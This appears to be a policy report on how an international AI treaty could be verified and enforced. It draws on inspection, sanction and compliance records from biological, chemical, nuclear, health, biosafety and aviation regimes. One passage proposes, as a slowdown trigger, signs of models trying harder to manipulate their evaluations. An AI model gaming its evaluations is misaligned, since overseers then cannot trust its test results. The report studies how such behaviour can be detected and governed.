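The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no verification system. Parties share information voluntarily and meet every five years to review the treaty. A unit of four people supports them. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records, yet it employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme.

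Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch violators and would expose American companies' secrets. AI developers could make the same argument against inspectors who want to read their code. The convention also lets states bring complaints to the Security Council, but this has worked little better. In 2022 Russia asked the Council to investigate laboratories in Ukraine that had American support, and only China voted with it.

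### How far the comparison holds

Chips resemble nuclear material in some ways, since a few factories make them and inspectors can monitor them with cameras and seals. Nuclear inspectors also already deal with dual use, since a centrifuge can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could cover the Taiwanese factories that make most AI chips.

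States could probably afford to keep permanent inspection posts at the 60 largest data centres, which would need roughly 600 inspectors. The IAEA spends about €540,000 a year per inspector, including its laboratories and cameras. At that rate, the posts would cost about €320 million a year, far less than the price of one such data centre.

The comparison with nuclear inspection fails when inspectors want to know what the chips have done. Enriching uranium leaves particles that an inspector can collect on a cloth, and a laboratory can use them to tell reactor fuel, usually up to 5% uranium-235, from weapons-grade material at about 90%. A finished training run leaves no such trace on a chip, so inspectors would have to rely on the operator's records or on technical verification methods that are still immature.

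Inspectors would also have less time to catch a violation of an AI treaty than of a nuclear one. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of the most dangerous nuclear material within one month, because a state would need about that long to turn it into a bomb. A large data centre could exceed the training cap in three days. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute a dangerous model needs, whereas the amount of plutonium a bomb needs changes little.

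Private ownership need not prevent inspections, since chemical weapons inspectors already visit many private factories. However, they check for particular chemicals and can often do so without exposing a company's other secrets, which is harder in a data centre that many customers share. National law can also weaken the right of entry. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Congress could include the same exception in a law implementing an AI treaty, and it could then apply to most large data centres, because they are in the United States.

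A ban on AI research would be more like the ban on biological weapons. Both concern knowledge that a small team can use in an ordinary building, and legal and illegal work can be almost identical. The Soviet programme suggests a determined government could break such a ban for years.

The nuclear treaty also lets five states keep their weapons, including the United States and China, but a halt to frontier training would have to bind the two leading powers. The closer precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors spent years outside each other's missile factories. They could weigh and scan vehicles that came out but could not enter the plants. Both governments accepted this because each received the same access it gave.

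### From consultation to force

Under most treaties, states with good evidence of a breach first consult the other party. This can resolve honest mistakes, such as when a university did not know that its new servers exceeded the chip limit. The United States and China could use their incident channel to ask about such cases, although neither government has promised to answer.

If talks fail, the other parties can withdraw benefits. They might suspend the offender's vote, as parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did with Syria, or refuse to approve its training runs. MIRI's proposed Council could also demand extra monitoring or make a country give up AI hardware. The parties have more to withdraw if the treaty provides access to models, chips or shared research, which is one reason Scholefield and colleagues favour sharing benefits.

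Trade measures affect countries that want little from the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan in which an international organisation would certify states that follow common standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. They cite a study that found treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and have enforcement mechanisms. An export ban on AI chips would hurt most countries quickly, because almost all of them import their chips. It would do little to the United States, whose companies design the chips, and China can make some of its own.

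Sanctions extend the pressure to banks, travel and the wider economy. They helped bring Iran to the 2015 deal that limited its nuclear programme, but they did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. The permanent members of the Security Council can veto UN sanctions, so the UN would never impose them on the United States or China.

Scher and colleagues would allow sabotage and military attacks, which they call "Protective Actions", as a last resort. A state would need credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, and its response would have to be necessary and proportionate. The state would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not annex territory, and it would have to end the operation once the threat had gone. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

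The Executive Council would review an attack, but a state would not need its approval in advance. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

The legal basis for attacking another country's data centres is weak. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments reject the idea that a state may strike first against a distant threat. Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The Charter also overrides other treaties where they conflict, and a country that never joined the agreement has not consented to such attacks.

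### The case for credible threats

A government tempted to cheat will compare the gain with the likely cost. If G is the gain, p the chance of detection and L the loss after detection, cheating does not pay when

p × L > G

Suppose a secret training run is worth $100 billion. To deter it, the penalty has to exceed $500 billion if the chance of detection is 20%, but only $125 billion if the chance is 80%. Wagman (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without the formula in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Wagman, who chaired the risk group of an international body that fights money laundering, argues that perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences severe enough that compliance becomes rational.

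Wagman proposes that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research or models trying harder to manipulate their evaluations. This would reduce arguments during a crisis about whether to act. Someone would still have to decide whether a warning sign had appeared, mostly using the companies' internal data.

Ordinary penalties may fail if a government expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance, because almost no loss would outweigh that gain. The other states would then have to stop the project physically before it succeeded. Scher and colleagues make the threat of attack explicit because they think clarity improves deterrence and lets the treaty limit attacks that states might carry out anyway. But if the danger from superintelligence is smaller or further away than they believe, the threat of war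 may be worse than the violation.

### Escalation and great-power immunity

Attacks on Iran's nuclear sites show how force can damage inspection. Israel and the United States bombed the sites in June 2025, and the IAEA still had no access to them in November 2026 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The war that began on 28 February 2026 brought further attacks on nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran has told the agency that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the country is under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026).

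The strikes destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But inspectors have never seen another plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025. The strikes may have delayed the programme while making it harder to know what remains. Strikes on an AI developer would also destroy less of what it needs, because it can keep copies of its code and model weights elsewhere and carry on with other chips.

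Mistakes would also do serious harm. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, although UN inspectors in the country had found no evidence of them. Evidence about AI would often be weaker, since a data centre used for illegal training looks the same from above as a legal one.

The threat of force also applies unequally. Another state might bomb a data centre in a small country, but none could bomb one in the United States or China without risking nuclear war. Smaller states could reasonably object to a treaty that allowed attacks on them and left the two countries most able to build superintelligence practically immune.

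Scher and colleagues mention some options that could be effective against a great power. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's large chip clusters, or make new chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them after a breach. Any of these would give a rival control over essential services, and stolen access codes could cause a national emergency. Scher and colleagues left these measures out of their draft, which relies on milder deterrents.

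### The lesson of the International Criminal Court

Most sanctions punish a whole country, but private companies train most frontier models. Pearce therefore argues that drafters should consider the International Criminal Court as well as weapons inspectors. The Court is the leading example of an international body that enforces rules against individuals, and it tries people for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression.

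Pearce sees two features worth borrowing. One is complementarity, the rule that the Court steps in only when a state is unwilling or unable to genuinely deal with a case. In an AI treaty, a country with a working supervisor would handle its own companies, and an international body would take over if the country had no such supervisor or its government was protecting the developer. A state that lacked capacity could hand over a case without breaching its duties, but the international body would need the experts that the state lacked.

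The other is the Court's detailed system of cooperation. An illegal training run might involve a company in one country, engineers in a second and chips in a third. Investigators would make no progress unless the treaty obliged all three countries to hand over evidence.

Pearce acknowledges that the model is limited because the Court tries people, not companies, and because governments are unlikely to let an international criminal court judge AI developers. Pearce suggests penalties closer to those in the EU's AI Act. Fines could work against a company with assets in many treaty countries, since any of those countries could collect them.

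The International Criminal Court has no police force and depends on states to make arrests. Mongolia, a member, hosted President Putin in 2024 despite the Court's warrant for his arrest. The United States, China and Russia have never joined, and in 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on several of the Court's judges and prosecutors. The Council of Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly denounces threats to the International Criminal Court* (2026) describes a resolution that calls on countries not to sanction judges for their work. An international AI body could face the same treatment if it ruled against a company that the United States or China wanted to protect.

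## How duties beyond a state's capacity affect compliance

Penalties can deter a government from choosing to break a treaty, but they do little when it lacks the means to comply. Scholars have debated since the 1990s whether most breaches are deliberate or result from a lack of capacity. No AI treaty is yet in force to test their theories on, but the theories have quite different implications for how to draft one.

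### Breaches as a problem to manage

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally try to keep their treaties. They call this an assumption because nobody could count every occasion on which states kept or broke their promises. It is plausible because following an existing rule saves officials from recalculating costs and benefits each time, most officials feel some obligation to obey the law, and a state can refuse to join a treaty that does not suit it.

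If this is right, few breaches are deliberate. Governments may read an unclear rule differently, or lack the experts, money and administration to carry it out. Some changes also take years, so a state that is still working towards compliance can look like a violator.

Capacity matters most when a treaty aims to change what private companies and citizens do. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only governments run such tests. But a government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide has to write and enforce rules for power stations and drivers. Similarly, the United States and China can keep humans in charge of major military actions by giving orders to their own forces, but a cap on AI training would require them to control every company and university with enough chips.

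Chayes and Chayes recommend technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes about what a rule means, and more openness about each state's conduct. A government suspected of a breach has to give reasons. The other parties can then address each one, for example by clarifying the rule or paying for missing equipment. This gradually resolves the honest failures and leaves any wilful violator without an excuse.

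This approach accepts some noncompliance. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits on American interstate highways, where the average driver exceeds the limit by perhaps ten miles an hour and the police mostly tolerate it. A treaty can likewise survive many small breaches, though it might collapse if breaches became too common or a major power committed a flagrant one. Such tolerance would suit late reports under the Framework Convention, but not a halt to frontier training if, as the halt's supporters believe, a single violation could be catastrophic. Chayes and Chayes also expect states to be stricter where national security is at stake.

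### Breaches as a problem of temptation

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but deny that this makes enforcement unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's school orchestras. She attends 15 concerts there, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and 15 in a district that made no cuts. Because the orchestras make equally few mistakes, she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking that her district's orchestras now play easier pieces.

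States also choose which treaties to negotiate, and they rarely spend years on one that they expect everyone to break, so most treaties require only modest changes. Downs and colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it requires states to depart far from what they would have done without it. States are more tempted to break deep treaties, so these treaties need stronger enforcement.

In a simple model of a trade deal by Downs and colleagues, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to equal cuts. Each would gain by keeping its tariff high while the other's was low, and as the cuts get deeper, this gain grows faster than the gain from cooperating. If one country cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a while. A 5% cut holds if the punishment lasts two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and beyond a cut of about 37%, even a permanent return to high tariffs is not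 enough to deter cheating. These figures depend on the payoffs assumed in the model, but the general pattern does not.

A duty to publish an AI policy report is shallow, since many governments would publish something anyway. MIRI's proposed training cap is very deep, because today's largest training runs far exceed it. In the tariff model, states punish a violation by going back to competing, which would hardly deter a government that expected to win the AI race.

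Both articles explain the success of the same oil pollution rules, but differently. Limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea worked badly for decades because nobody could watch the captains. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks on new tankers, and nearly all owners complied. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that officials could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost to its operator of about $20,000 a day. Each explanation seems to need the other, because a port can detain the right ships only if its inspectors can tell which ones break the rules.

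The table applies each theory to four AI duties.

| Duty | If incapacity causes most breaches | If temptation causes most breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an AI policy report | Small administrations are late; a template and some training mostly solve this | Nearly everyone complies, because skipping the report gains little |
| Assess AI systems in public services | Quality depends on trained staff | Ministries go easy on systems they want to use |
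| Test frontier models before release | Few states manage it until they can share laboratories | States with good laboratories still wave through their own companies' models |
| Keep training below a cap | Violations occur in small clusters that weak agencies overlooked | Violations occur in the states with the most chips and the most to gain |

The predictions differ most on the training cap. A country without large data centres will struggle to break it, however weak its agencies are. If temptation is the main problem, the most likely violators are the United States and China, which need technical help the least.

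### Who joins a treaty

Comparing states inside a treaty with states outside it can be misleading. Suppose 50 out of 100 countries already assess the AI systems in their public services, and a treaty then makes these assessments compulsory for its parties. Of those 50 countries, 45 join, along with five of the others, and no country changes what it does. Now 90% of the parties carry out assessments, compared with 10% of the countries outside, which makes the treaty seem to have had a large effect when it had none.

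This selection problem already affects the Framework Convention. The EU had the AI Act in place before it ratified the Convention, so even perfect EU compliance would show very little about what the Convention achieves.

Selection can also make a treaty look harmful. Governments that face criticism for using AI to watch their citizens might join to improve their reputation, and the parties would then have worse records than non-parties. Researchers can compare each country's record before and after it joins, but a government may join because it was already about to change its practices.

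### What the statistical studies found

*Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. It scored each state yearly on a five-point scale covering murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, and counted how many of six core UN human rights treaties the state had ratified. The main model used 2,058 state-year observations and controlled for wealth, trade, population, democracy and past repression.

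States that had ratified more treaties tended to be more repressive. For an average democracy whose citizens belonged to no international campaign groups or other NGOs, the predicted chance of "widespread" repression was 21% if it had ratified no treaties and 33% if it had ratified all six. For an average autocracy, the figures were 32% and 46%. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that ratification is often an empty promise that makes a government look respectable and shields it from further pressure. Citizens' membership of international NGOs, however, was associated with less repression. For an autocracy that had ratified all six treaties, the predicted chance was 37% rather than 46% if its citizens had strong links to these organisations.

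The harmful effect of ratification is far from certain. It shrinks by about half and is no longer statistically significant when the model allows for differences between years. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also acknowledge they cannot tell whether ratification encouraged repression or whether the states that ratified were already getting worse.

In *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, Fariss (2017) found that human rights monitors have changed their standards over time. If monitors become stricter, a government can behave better and still get the same score. After correcting for this, Fariss found that ratification is associated with greater respect for human rights. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had looked for bias by comparing the length and detail of reports on torture in 15 countries before and after ratification, but that comparison would not reveal stricter judgements. Human rights treaties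 therefore seem unlikely to generally make governments behave worse, though some governments may well use them as cover for abuses.

Cole (2015), in *Mind the Gap*, used two-stage regressions to test whether capacity affects compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Researchers often use this method when the supposed cause, such as joining a treaty, is itself a choice. States with more effective bureaucracies complied better, including with the rules against torture and killing. This supports Chayes and Chayes. Even a ban on torture requires capacity, because a government has to train and supervise thousands of police officers and prison guards.

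Capacity only partly explains compliance. A 2010 study by Tanja Börzel and colleagues compared how often EU countries faced proceedings for breaking EU law. Small countries with efficient bureaucracies had the best records, and politically powerful countries had the worst, perhaps because they had less to fear from the Commission. Under the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution, countries with greater political capacity did not comply better, even though the text was clear and the parties had enough time to comply.

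The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 review led by Steven Hoffman, a Canadian global health researcher. Hoffman writes in an article for the campaign group Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 24,096 records and identified 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. It pooled the results of the 82 stronger studies and found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Only those on trade and finance consistently succeeded. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that enforcement mechanisms could make other kinds of treaty more effective.

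The review favours Downs and colleagues, but not decisively, because states may accept strong enforcement mainly where they already want a treaty to work, as in trade, where each country gains when the others comply. The review also measured whether treaties achieved their aims, which is different from whether states kept them. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the whaling convention once complied fully with catch limits that were too high to save the whales. Similarly, every government could fulfil a duty to test AI models but use tests that miss the danger.

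### How an unrealistic duty does harm

A duty that is too hard can keep out the most careful governments. If a ministry's lawyers know that it cannot test a frontier model, and that incapacity rarely excuses a breach, they should advise against ratifying. The same risk would not deter a government that never meant to comply. How much this harms the treaty depends on which states stay out. A training cap could work without Malawi, but tracking chips would be much harder without Malaysia, a suspected smuggling route. Downs and colleagues suggest that a smaller membership may help, because a group without likely violators can set stricter rules and enforce them, though they say they do not know how often states have to choose between more members and stricter rules.

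Other governments may ratify the treaty and do nothing to carry it out, because ratification brings credit at once and a failure to act may go unnoticed for years. A government criticised for its facial recognition cameras, for example, could cite the treaty as proof of its good intentions.

A ministry that cannot do the work can also report that it has. For example, states score their own readiness for epidemics every year. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* reports that experts routinely question these scores because governments can manipulate them, and that outside evaluations are voluntary. An AI ministry could take a model's score on a public quiz and report it as the result of a test for dangerous capabilities. This is worse than admitting failure, because other countries might rely on the result.

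Even honest reporting takes time from scarce experts. If a country has three officials who understand AI testing and each spends two months a year on treaty reports, it loses a sixth of its expert time.

Duties that most parties cannot meet can also weaken compliance among states that could easily meet them. When most parties miss a duty, missing it no longer causes a scandal, and a government that is deliberately cheating can pass for one that tried and failed.

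### What a missed duty reveals

Suppose 200 states join a treaty and 20 of them are cheating. Cheaters miss a particular duty 90% of the time, so 18 of them miss it. If the duty is realistic, honest states miss it only 5% of the time, so nine of the 180 honest states miss it too. A state that misses the duty therefore has a 67% chance (18 of 27) of being a cheater.

Now suppose the duty is so hard that honest states miss it 60% of the time. The same 18 cheaters miss it, along with 108 honest states, and the probability falls to 14%. In general, if c is the share of cheaters, m the rate at which cheaters miss the duty and h the rate at which honest states miss it, the probability that a state which missed the duty is cheating is

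cm / (cm + (1 − c)h)

| Honest states that miss the duty | All states that miss it | Share of those that are cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 | 67% |
| 10% | 36 | 50% |
| 30% | 72 | 25% |
| 60% | 126 | 14% |

An agency that investigated every missed duty would have to open 126 cases instead of 27 to find the same 18 cheaters. It would probably investigate only some missed duties, or stop investigating them. If the parties imposed penalties only when cheating was more likely than not, they could penalize a missed duty as long as fewer than 10% of honest states missed it. Above that rate, cheaters could miss the duty without penalty, and more states might be tempted to cheat.

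Waiting for repeated failures would not help much. With the harder duty, three misses in a row would raise the probability from 14% to only 27%, even if each year's result were independent of the last. The actual increase would be smaller, because a state with no laboratory this year will probably have none next year.

Helping states comply can make a missed duty useful evidence of cheating again. If the other parties pay for a laboratory and train its staff, an honest state's chance of missing the duty might fall from 60% to 5%, and the probability that a miss meant cheating would rise to 67%. Chayes and Chayes recommend help because it lets more states comply, but it also makes punishment fairer and more accurate, which should appeal to Downs and colleagues. Help works only if it removes the obstacle to compliance, so it would not enable states to meet a duty to prove that a frontier model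 is safe.

### The case for ambitious duties

Realistic duties can also be too easy. If drafters include only what every state can do today, governments have little reason to build anything new, and the treaty may achieve nothing. Some duties that look impossible might become possible because a treaty created demand for the means to carry them out.

Chayes and Chayes defend human rights treaties partly on these grounds. Many states were far from complying when they joined, but the treaties were meant to start a process that would slowly bring behaviour closer to the ideal. Chayes and Chayes believe that this helped inspire the revolutions of the 1980s against authoritarian governments in Latin America and Eastern Europe. That historical judgement would be hard to test. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's finding on international organisations gives it some support. They argue that campaigners use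 the promises in treaties to press governments, even when the governments did not mean them.

Reporting may also build capacity. The political scientists Creamer and Simmons found that states' human rights practices tend to improve after they report to human rights bodies, partly because officials learn from preparing the reports. But the states that most need to learn may be the least likely to report. In a separate article on the Convention against Torture, Creamer and Simmons found that whether a government submits its reports depends heavily on its institutional capacity, its commitment to human rights and what its neighbours do.

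An AI treaty could help an underfunded testing body such as CAISI negotiate its budget, because its head could tell the finance ministry that the country would break international law without more evaluators. A treaty could also create a market for outside testing. If 40 states each spent $1 million a year on outside tests, they could together pay for about 114 technical staff at the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 each. That is roughly the size of AISI's technical team, and no single state would have to build its own.

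This argument is strongest when money can buy what is missing, such as staff, computers or a secure building, and weaker for unsolved scientific problems. A legal deadline might speed up research into reliable safety tests, but it might also push officials to approve whatever test exists by then. A duty also does not guarantee funding. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, was the first treaty under which parties promised significant funds to cover developing countries' extra costs. The Framework Convention has no such fund.

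### Telling the two effects apart

In the first few years, a duty that builds capacity may look the same as one that does harm, because many states miss both. If the duty is building capacity, parties should go on to hire evaluators and raise budgets faster than similar countries outside the treaty, and faster than they did before joining. Each year, fewer of the states that report honestly should miss the duty. If budgets stay flat while reports become more positive, compliance has probably not improved.

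An outside body could check whether states are able to test AI models for dangerous abilities by giving national laboratories a model with a hidden dangerous ability and counting how many find it. If 30 states report that they can do this testing and only six laboratories succeed, the reports are unreliable. The parties should also track compliance with easier duties, such as meeting simple reporting deadlines. If governments start missing those deadlines after the parties have excused failures on model testing, the harder duty may be weakening compliance with the rest of the treaty.

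The best evidence on capacity would come from an experiment. If 40 states asked for help with testing and the treaty's fund could pay for only 20 at first, it could choose them by lottery. Suppose that two years later, 16 of the 20 helped states carry out the duty and only eight of the other 20 do. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. Incapacity would then explain many of the failures, and the fund could expect its help to work for the remaining states too.

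If the help did not improve compliance, the governments might be unwilling, the help might be poor, or the duty might be impossible for anyone. The parties could check for the last problem by looking at the best-equipped states. If AISI and its counterparts could not carry out the duty either, despite good access to the models and enough money, the parties would have to change the duty.

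## What happened in other treaties that asked for new state capacity

Several older international agreements required governments to build laboratories, inspectorates or legal controls that many of them lacked. The effort to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer was a near-complete success, but about two-thirds of states missed the extended deadline for meeting a set of health rules.

### Detecting outbreaks

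The International Health Regulations, a World Health Organization (WHO) agreement, bind 196 states. They entered into force in 2007 and gave each state until 15 June 2012 to build "core capacities" to detect, assess and report health events of international concern, according to WHO's *Accelerating Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2013). These capacities require laboratories, trained investigators and staff at ports and airports, but the Regulations provided no fund to pay for them. Some countries had warned in 2005 that the capacities would be hard to build, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

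According to slides on the website of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, only 42 states (21%) met the 2012 deadline, and none of the 47 in WHO's African region did. States could ask for two more years. In the Americas, 29 of 35 states asked for and received the extension, according to PAHO, the regional health organisation. By June 2014 another 20 states had caught up, but 51 had not told WHO what they intended and 79 (40% of the parties) had asked for a second extension, which required them to explain the "exceptional circumstances" behind their delay.

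Ebola showed how much harm the gaps could do. It spread in Guinea for about three months before anyone identified it in March 2014, and the epidemic killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. Donors had increased their support only towards the end of the first five years. Legge (2025) reports that the United States later funded 30 countries. A WHO review committee criticised the states that were making no progress, but states faced no penalty for missing the deadline. *Failure of core capacities under the WHO International Health Regulations*, a legal analysis from the COVID-19 period, found that about two-thirds of parties had still failed to carry out the duty.

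Much of this record is based on scores that states give themselves every year, using a questionnaire that had 24 indicators when WHO introduced it in 2018, according to WHO's *IHR core capacities*. Since 2016, more than 100 states have also invited outside experts to score them, and comparisons have generally found that governments rate themselves higher than the experts do.

Even outside scores were a poor guide to how countries fared in the pandemic. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a private ranking, put the United States first in the world for preparedness, but more than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or death rates. It did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and each other. A 2023 reanalysis by Ledesma and colleagues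 adjusted for age and unreported deaths, and found that better-prepared countries had lower excess mortality, though the United States was an exception. Laboratories and trained staff therefore probably helped, but the scores could not measure whether a government would use them well. A score that credits a state for having an AI testing laboratory would have the same weakness.

In 2024, governments amended the Regulations to add a committee on implementation and a mechanism to help poorer countries find money. The amendments took effect in September 2025, 13 years after the original deadline.

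### Laws against weapons

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004. It binds every UN member without needing ratification. States must make it a crime for non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must guard the relevant materials and control their export. The resolution gave states six months to submit a first report but set no deadline for the laws and controls.

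About 185 of the 193 UN members had sent at least one report by 2022. After more than two decades, however, it is unknown how many have done what the resolution requires, and there is no official success rate. The 1540 Committee, which oversees the resolution, records each country's measures in a matrix, but it states in *1540 Matrices* that the matrices are "not a tool for measuring compliance". The committee mostly matches states that ask for help with donors that offer it. It reports that it took part in 29 outreach events in 2022, about half of them online.

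The Chemical Weapons Convention has much better figures. Its parties must ban and punish prohibited activities, including by their own citizens abroad, and control trade in listed chemicals. In 2003 they agreed to have the necessary laws in place by November 2005. The table shows where they stood in July 2025, according to the *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) from OPCW, the organisation that runs the treaty.

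| Task | Parties that report doing it, out of 193 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name a national authority | 192 | 99% |
| Pass some law | 166 | 86% |
| Pass a law with all the minimum contents | 130 | 67% |
| Apply the 2020 changes to the list of chemicals | 82 | 43% |

In 2013, 107 parties had a complete law, and the number has since grown by about two a year. At that rate, the other 63 parties would not all have one until the late 2050s.

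Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A law of this kind costs little to write, and the OPCW reviews drafts for free and pairs less experienced authorities with mentors. Of the 27 parties that have reported no law, 25 have a draft. Some drafts have been stuck for years, and only nine of the 27 answered the OPCW's latest request for information. A country with no chemical industry may well see no urgent need for a law. EU governments, which have far more money and a larger industry to supervise, were also late in naming their AI authorities.

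The low figure for the list of chemicals is a warning for AI treaties with adjustable thresholds. Changes to the list added the Novichok group of nerve agents. Some national laws refer to the treaty's list and needed no amendment, but others had copied it and went out of date. Five years later, 99 parties had either not acted or not told the OPCW that they had.

Rich and powerful states missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadline for destroying their stocks. States with chemical weapons had until April 2007, or April 2012 with the longest extension allowed. The United States, Russia and Libya all missed the later date, and the United States did not finish until July 2023, after spending tens of billions of dollars. Local opposition to incinerators and the search for safer methods caused much of the American delay. In 2011 the other parties agreed to let the work continue, with regular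 progress reports and continued inspection. All three countries eventually destroyed their declared stocks.

Unlike the United States, Syria under Assad hid part of its arsenal. In June 2026 its new authorities declared facilities, munitions and storage sites that the Assad government had not, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. Patience worked with the United States because inspectors could watch the stockpile shrink, but it would have achieved little with Assad's government.

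### Assessing modified organisms

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, in force since 2003, is the closest match to a duty to assess AI risks. It covers living modified organisms, such as seeds with genes altered in a laboratory. Before a new one can enter a country for planting, the government must decide whether to allow it, normally within 270 days and based on a scientific risk assessment. An official in a small ministry must therefore judge a complicated foreign product, mostly from data the company supplies.

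The Protocol makes this easier by letting the importing state require the exporter to carry out the assessment and pay for it. The state then needs people who can find faults in an assessment, a smaller team than it would need to produce one. The Protocol does not postpone the duty until a state has these people.

A survey from before October 2014, summarised by IISD, a Canadian research institute, found that 66 parties to the Cartagena Protocol (39%) had never assessed a modified organism. It also found, from a separate question, that 27 (16%) lacked the capacity to identify, assess or monitor them. A party with no assessments has not necessarily failed, since perhaps no company ever applied. By 2022 almost all parties had permanent biosafety staff, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Protocol's parent treaty. It is harder to establish whether those staff do good assessments.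 The current official review will count the parties that carry out assessments, but the Convention's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* lists the parties' own reports as the source.

Reporting under the Cartagena Protocol has improved. Of 173 parties, 119 (69%) sent their latest report on time, and 78% had sent it by June 2026, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026). Belize and Libya had received formal cautions for missing earlier reports. Both then accepted money from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, and filed reports. It is impossible to separate the effect of the cautions from that of the money.

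Legislation has moved more slowly. The committee was following 18 plans from parties that lacked biosafety measures, and eight more parties had not sent the plans it requested. It acknowledged "only limited progress" despite its efforts and some limited funding. It noted that technical staff could help draft a law but had no control over whether parliament adopted it. An earlier UN project had helped countries write national biosafety frameworks, and for some parties that framework is still the only thing on the official website.

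Some of the gaps have little to do with expertise. Each party must name a contact for emergencies in which a modified organism escapes across a border. The committee listed 25 parties that had not provided these contact details, including Brazil, one of the world's largest growers of modified crops, and Romania. By comparison, Services Australia had an inbox to receive OpenAI's warning, although it left the warning there overnight.

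Papua New Guinea has sent none of its last three biosafety reports. It is also one of only two parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention with no law to implement it and no known draft of one. Small administrations often use the same few officials for many treaties, and duties under an AI treaty would compete for their time.

The parties also disagree about the science. In October 2025 a small minority of them blocked work on further guidance for risk assessment, according to *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop* (Lim, 2025), published by the Third World Network, an advocacy group. Methods designed for crops on land do not suit some newer organisms. A year later the parties adopted a decision on risk assessment at their meeting in Yerevan (Convention on Biological Diversity, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action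 for nature*, 2026). Methods for evaluating AI have the same problem, but they become outdated much faster, sometimes within months.

### Audits of aviation and banking

Outside auditors can find out whether a law has changed anything. ICAO's auditors ask a state's aviation authority several hundred questions and request evidence. The percentage of satisfactory answers is the state's "effective implementation" score. The average score in the 2022–2024 audits was 68.67%, but only 56.05% for accident investigation, according to ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024*.

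The average for 2025 was 69%. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* identifies the weakest points as fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out ongoing inspections.

The most serious finding is a "significant safety concern". ICAO's *Safety audit results USOAP interactive viewer* explains that this means the state is not supervising well enough, not necessarily that a particular airline is unsafe. Other governments can act on such a finding. After ICAO raised one about Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the Thai authority had to recertify its airlines. ICAO lifted the warning in 2017.

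Nigeria's audit score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Officials knew from the audit exactly what to fix, and ICAO checked the fixes. A vague instruction to "strengthen capacity" gives a state much less guidance. But aviation authorities also have a commercial reason to improve, because airlines need foreign airports to let them land. Most AI supervisors would lack that incentive.

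The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The standards are not a treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. Since 2013, FATF reviewers, who are mostly officials from other countries, have rated each country separately on its laws and on what those laws achieve. They rate what the laws achieve as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes, as the Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission's *Financial Action Task Force Immediate Outcomes explained* sets out.

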